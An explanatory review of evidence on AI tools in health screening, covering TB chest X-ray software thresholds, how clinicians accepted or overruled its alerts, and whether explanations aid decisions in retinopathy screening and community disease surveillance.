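*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the charity Médecins Sans Frontières chose the threshold score for referring people for tuberculosis testing in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. The laboratory could handle about 30 referrals a day from a site that screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer no more than 35% of them. Staff began with a threshold of 25 out of 100, then raised it to 28 after two weeks and to 32 about eight months later. Of the 3,994 people tested because of their score, 633 (15.8%) had tuberculosis.

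The score is easy to mistake for a probability. In Tondo, 1.5% of people with scores from 28 to 31 tested positive for tuberculosis, compared with 39% of those with scores of 60 or more. A worker who read a score of 30 as a 30% chance of tuberculosis would overestimate the risk about twentyfold.

Raising the threshold from 28 to 32 would have saved 402 tests and missed seven of 340 known cases, or about 57 tests saved per missed case. The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 cases (26%). The 15.5% given in the paper's discussion counts only the cases missed by raising the threshold from 50 to 60. These figures exclude people with tuberculosis who were not tested.

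### What an explanation could add to a probability

A tool could display the message, "Of every 12 people here with this result, one has tuberculosis." That is enough for a health worker to decide whether to test flagged people in general. An explanation is useful beyond that only if it helps the worker tell which alerts are more likely to be false. A heatmap on a chest X-ray might do this if it highlights a necklace.

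Suppose workers in the 10,000-person example used heatmaps to dismiss 300 false alerts and three true ones. They would save about 100 tests for each missed case, more than the 57 Tondo saved by raising its threshold. If they dismissed only 90 false alerts along with the three true ones, they would save 31 tests per missed case. A programme with results like Tondo's would then do better to raise the threshold, which doesn't require AI explanations.

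A plausible reason can also mislead. Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Computer‐Aided Detection Software in Tuberculosis Case Finding*, tested software on 3,705 outpatients at 13 township health centres in Henan, China. Old tuberculosis leaves scars that can look like active disease. The software wrongly flagged 20 of the 36 people who had recovered from tuberculosis, compared with 178 of the 3,593 people who had neither past nor active tuberculosis. A worker who saw a heatmap over an old scar might therefore dismiss the alert.

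| Patient's history | Alerts | Alerts that experts judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Previous tuberculosis | 46 | 26 (57%) |
| No previous tuberculosis | 222 | 44 (20%) |

Dismissing an alert because of an old tuberculosis scar would usually be a mistake, because alerts were right far more often for people with previous tuberculosis, many of whom had active disease again. A probability calculated for people with the same history would have guided the worker better than the scar. However, the numbers are small, and the experts based their judgments on X-rays rather than sputum tests.

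The probability would also have to be estimated from local data. Cao and colleagues cite a study of the same software version in Ho Chi Minh City, where its specificity was 41%, compared with 95% in Henan. The threshold cannot explain this gap, because it was higher in Ho Chi Minh City (0.83, compared with 0.5 in Henan), and a higher threshold should produce fewer false alerts.

### Readers who overrule the software

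The Henan study recorded what the local radiologists thought before and after they saw the software's result. In 226 cases, the software flagged active tuberculosis on an X-ray that the radiologist had read as negative for it. The radiologists accepted only 30 of these alerts (13%).

Most of the radiologists' rejections were correct, but the study's counts imply that between 45 and 51 of the 226 alerts were right. Even if all 30 accepted alerts were among these, the radiologists rejected at least 15 correct ones. Those rejections mattered because the radiologists had found only 25 of the 76 cases by themselves, while the software had found 70. The physicians in the South African X-ray experiment also did worse than their tool alone.

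Cao and colleagues blame a lack of confidence in the software and recommend training and advocacy. Advocacy might lead radiologists to accept more alerts, whether correct or not. In this study, that would have found up to 51 more cases but led to at least 175 more unnecessary referrals, a trade-off that may well be worthwhile. The study did not vary explanations, and the saliency-map experiments with hospital clinicians give little reason to expect that a heatmap would have made the radiologists much better at choosing which alerts to accept.

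*Computer-Aided Detection for Chest Radiography to Improve the Quality of Tuberculosis Diagnosis* (Innes, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger programme in Vietnam. Physicians at up to eight district facilities read 24,945 X-rays in 2022 alongside software whose result they could ignore. In the last three months, they agreed with the software on 89.5% of X-rays, compared with the 84% agreement they would have reached by flagging nobody.

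Overall agreement between the physicians and the software hid the important cases where they differed. Over nine months, the physicians read 2,105 of the 3,650 X-rays that the software had classified as negative for tuberculosis, and none of those patients went for a confirmatory test.

| Who flagged the X-ray | Patients with a valid test | Confirmed tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Physician and software | 1,337 | 387 (28.9%) |
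| Physician only | 720 | 10 (1.4%) |
| Software only | 0 | Unknown |

The programme missed about 30 cases if the untested patients had tuberculosis as rarely as those flagged only by the physician, and about 600 if they had it as often as those flagged by both the physician and the screening tool. Innes and colleagues think physicians probably missed cases, which is plausible, but only tests could show how many. Testing a random sample of 200 of the untested patients would have narrowed the range greatly. If ten had tested positive, for example, the likely number of missed cases would have been between about 60 and 190.

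Programmes have the same difficulty with people below the threshold. The Ugandan programme in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* asked for sputum from everyone who scored above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it could find many of the cases that a higher threshold would miss. It still had few test results for people with the lowest scores.

Innes and colleagues also credit their programme with a rise in confirmed tuberculosis cases from 858 to 2,112 per 100,000 X-rays. There was no comparison group, and new facilities joined during the programme. The software flagged 12.9% of X-rays in the first three months and 16.3% in the last three, although its threshold stayed the same. This suggests that the patients had changed, so the rise in cases may have had little to do with how physicians used the software.

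Data from working programmes are better at revealing workflow problems. In Vietnam, the X-ray was often ordered by one person, read by another and followed up by a third who decided on the sputum test, all in different rooms, so a heatmap on the reader's screen might never reach the person who orders the test. In a clinic in Maputo, the software scored X-rays but clinicians made decisions without using the scores, according to *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening*.

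Carnimeo and colleagues interviewed ten staff who used the software in Tondo. One rated their confidence in it at 70 out of 100 because it had cleared X-rays on which they could plainly see something. Staff valued having a radiologist who could overrule it and refer the patient anyway. Their confidence grew as they saw how many alerts the laboratory confirmed and learned that they could have the threshold changed. Staff can use local results like these to judge how far to trust the tool in general, but not whether it is right about a particular patient.

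### Eye screening in Thailand

Nurses in Thailand photograph the eyes of people with diabetes to look for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Specialists elsewhere used to read the photographs, which took up to ten weeks, according to Slashdot's *Google's Medical AI Was Super Accurate in a Lab*. Google's software could in principle give a result at once.

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics to find out what affected the software and the nurses' work. The tool has since changed, and this early study remains useful mainly as a record of practical obstacles, such as the poor lighting that spoiled many photographs. It did not compare nurses' decisions with and without explanations.

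*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports later results from 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The software was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening retinopathy, but this figure does not measure the nurses' accuracy. Specialists checked every image as a precaution.

The programme referred 31.5% of the patients, some for suspected eye disease, some for poor eyesight, and some because the software could not grade their photographs. A nurse would respond differently to each reason. "Photograph too dark" suggests taking another one, while "signs of retinopathy" means that the patient should see a specialist. These messages may be more useful to the nurse than a heatmap, even though they do not explain how the model assessed the retina.

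### Alerts from villages

Community surveillance starts with reports from people. In *Village health work in the primary healthcare of Zimbabwe*, village health workers describe visiting a home to check a rumour of disease before they report it to environmental health staff, who verify it. The village workers usually carry a paper form to the clinic, and phone only in exceptional cases, if they have airtime. Ghana's guidelines call for a volunteer in every community who sends in a register each month, so a case that waits for the register may be weeks old when the clinic learns of it. *Community-based surveillance system structures and knowledge level of community-based surveillance volunteers* found a volunteer in only 65% of 1,381 communities.

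*Strengthening Outbreak Detection in Africa to Achieve the 7-1-7 Global Framework* cites programmes in Indonesia, Sierra Leone and Uganda in which 96% of volunteers' alerts matched the case definition. This figure, another measure of agreement, shows that volunteers applied the definition correctly, but not how many patients had the disease or how many outbreaks the volunteers missed.

None of these systems depends on AI. AfyaData, a phone app for reporting illness in people and animals, comes closer. *Proceedings from the CIHLMU 2025 symposium* describes it as a community-based AI tool and lists unreliable electricity, limited digital skills and funding as its main difficulties. *Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health* says community health workers in Tanzania used it to detect risks that the formal system had missed, and argues that such alerts should serve the village before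 they serve distant officials. Neither claim shows that AI explanations improved anyone's decisions.

A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that tested AI explanations in community surveillance in Africa or South Asia. *Generative AI-Driven Decision-Making for Disease Control and Pandemic Preparedness Model 4.0* (2025) surveyed the attitudes of 103 people in Bangladesh, only one of whom was a disease surveillance officer. *From Knowledge to Legitimacy* (2026) cites a review that found limited evidence of AI in real use in the health systems of poorer countries.

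Explanations might matter more when an AI system flags a possible outbreak in a place than when it reads an X-ray. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, describes an American system and why health departments insisted that people verify every alert. A sudden rise in hospital admissions may look like an outbreak when a hospital has only changed how it records them. If an officer were told that the whole rise came from one hospital, they could phone that hospital to check.

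The next step for a suspected case of tuberculosis is a sputum test, regardless of which area the heatmap highlights. Health workers have more to decide after an outbreak alert. "30% chance of an outbreak" helps a village worker judge how worried to be, while "six children with watery diarrhoea in three days, all from homes near the east well" also helps them decide which homes to visit and which water to test.
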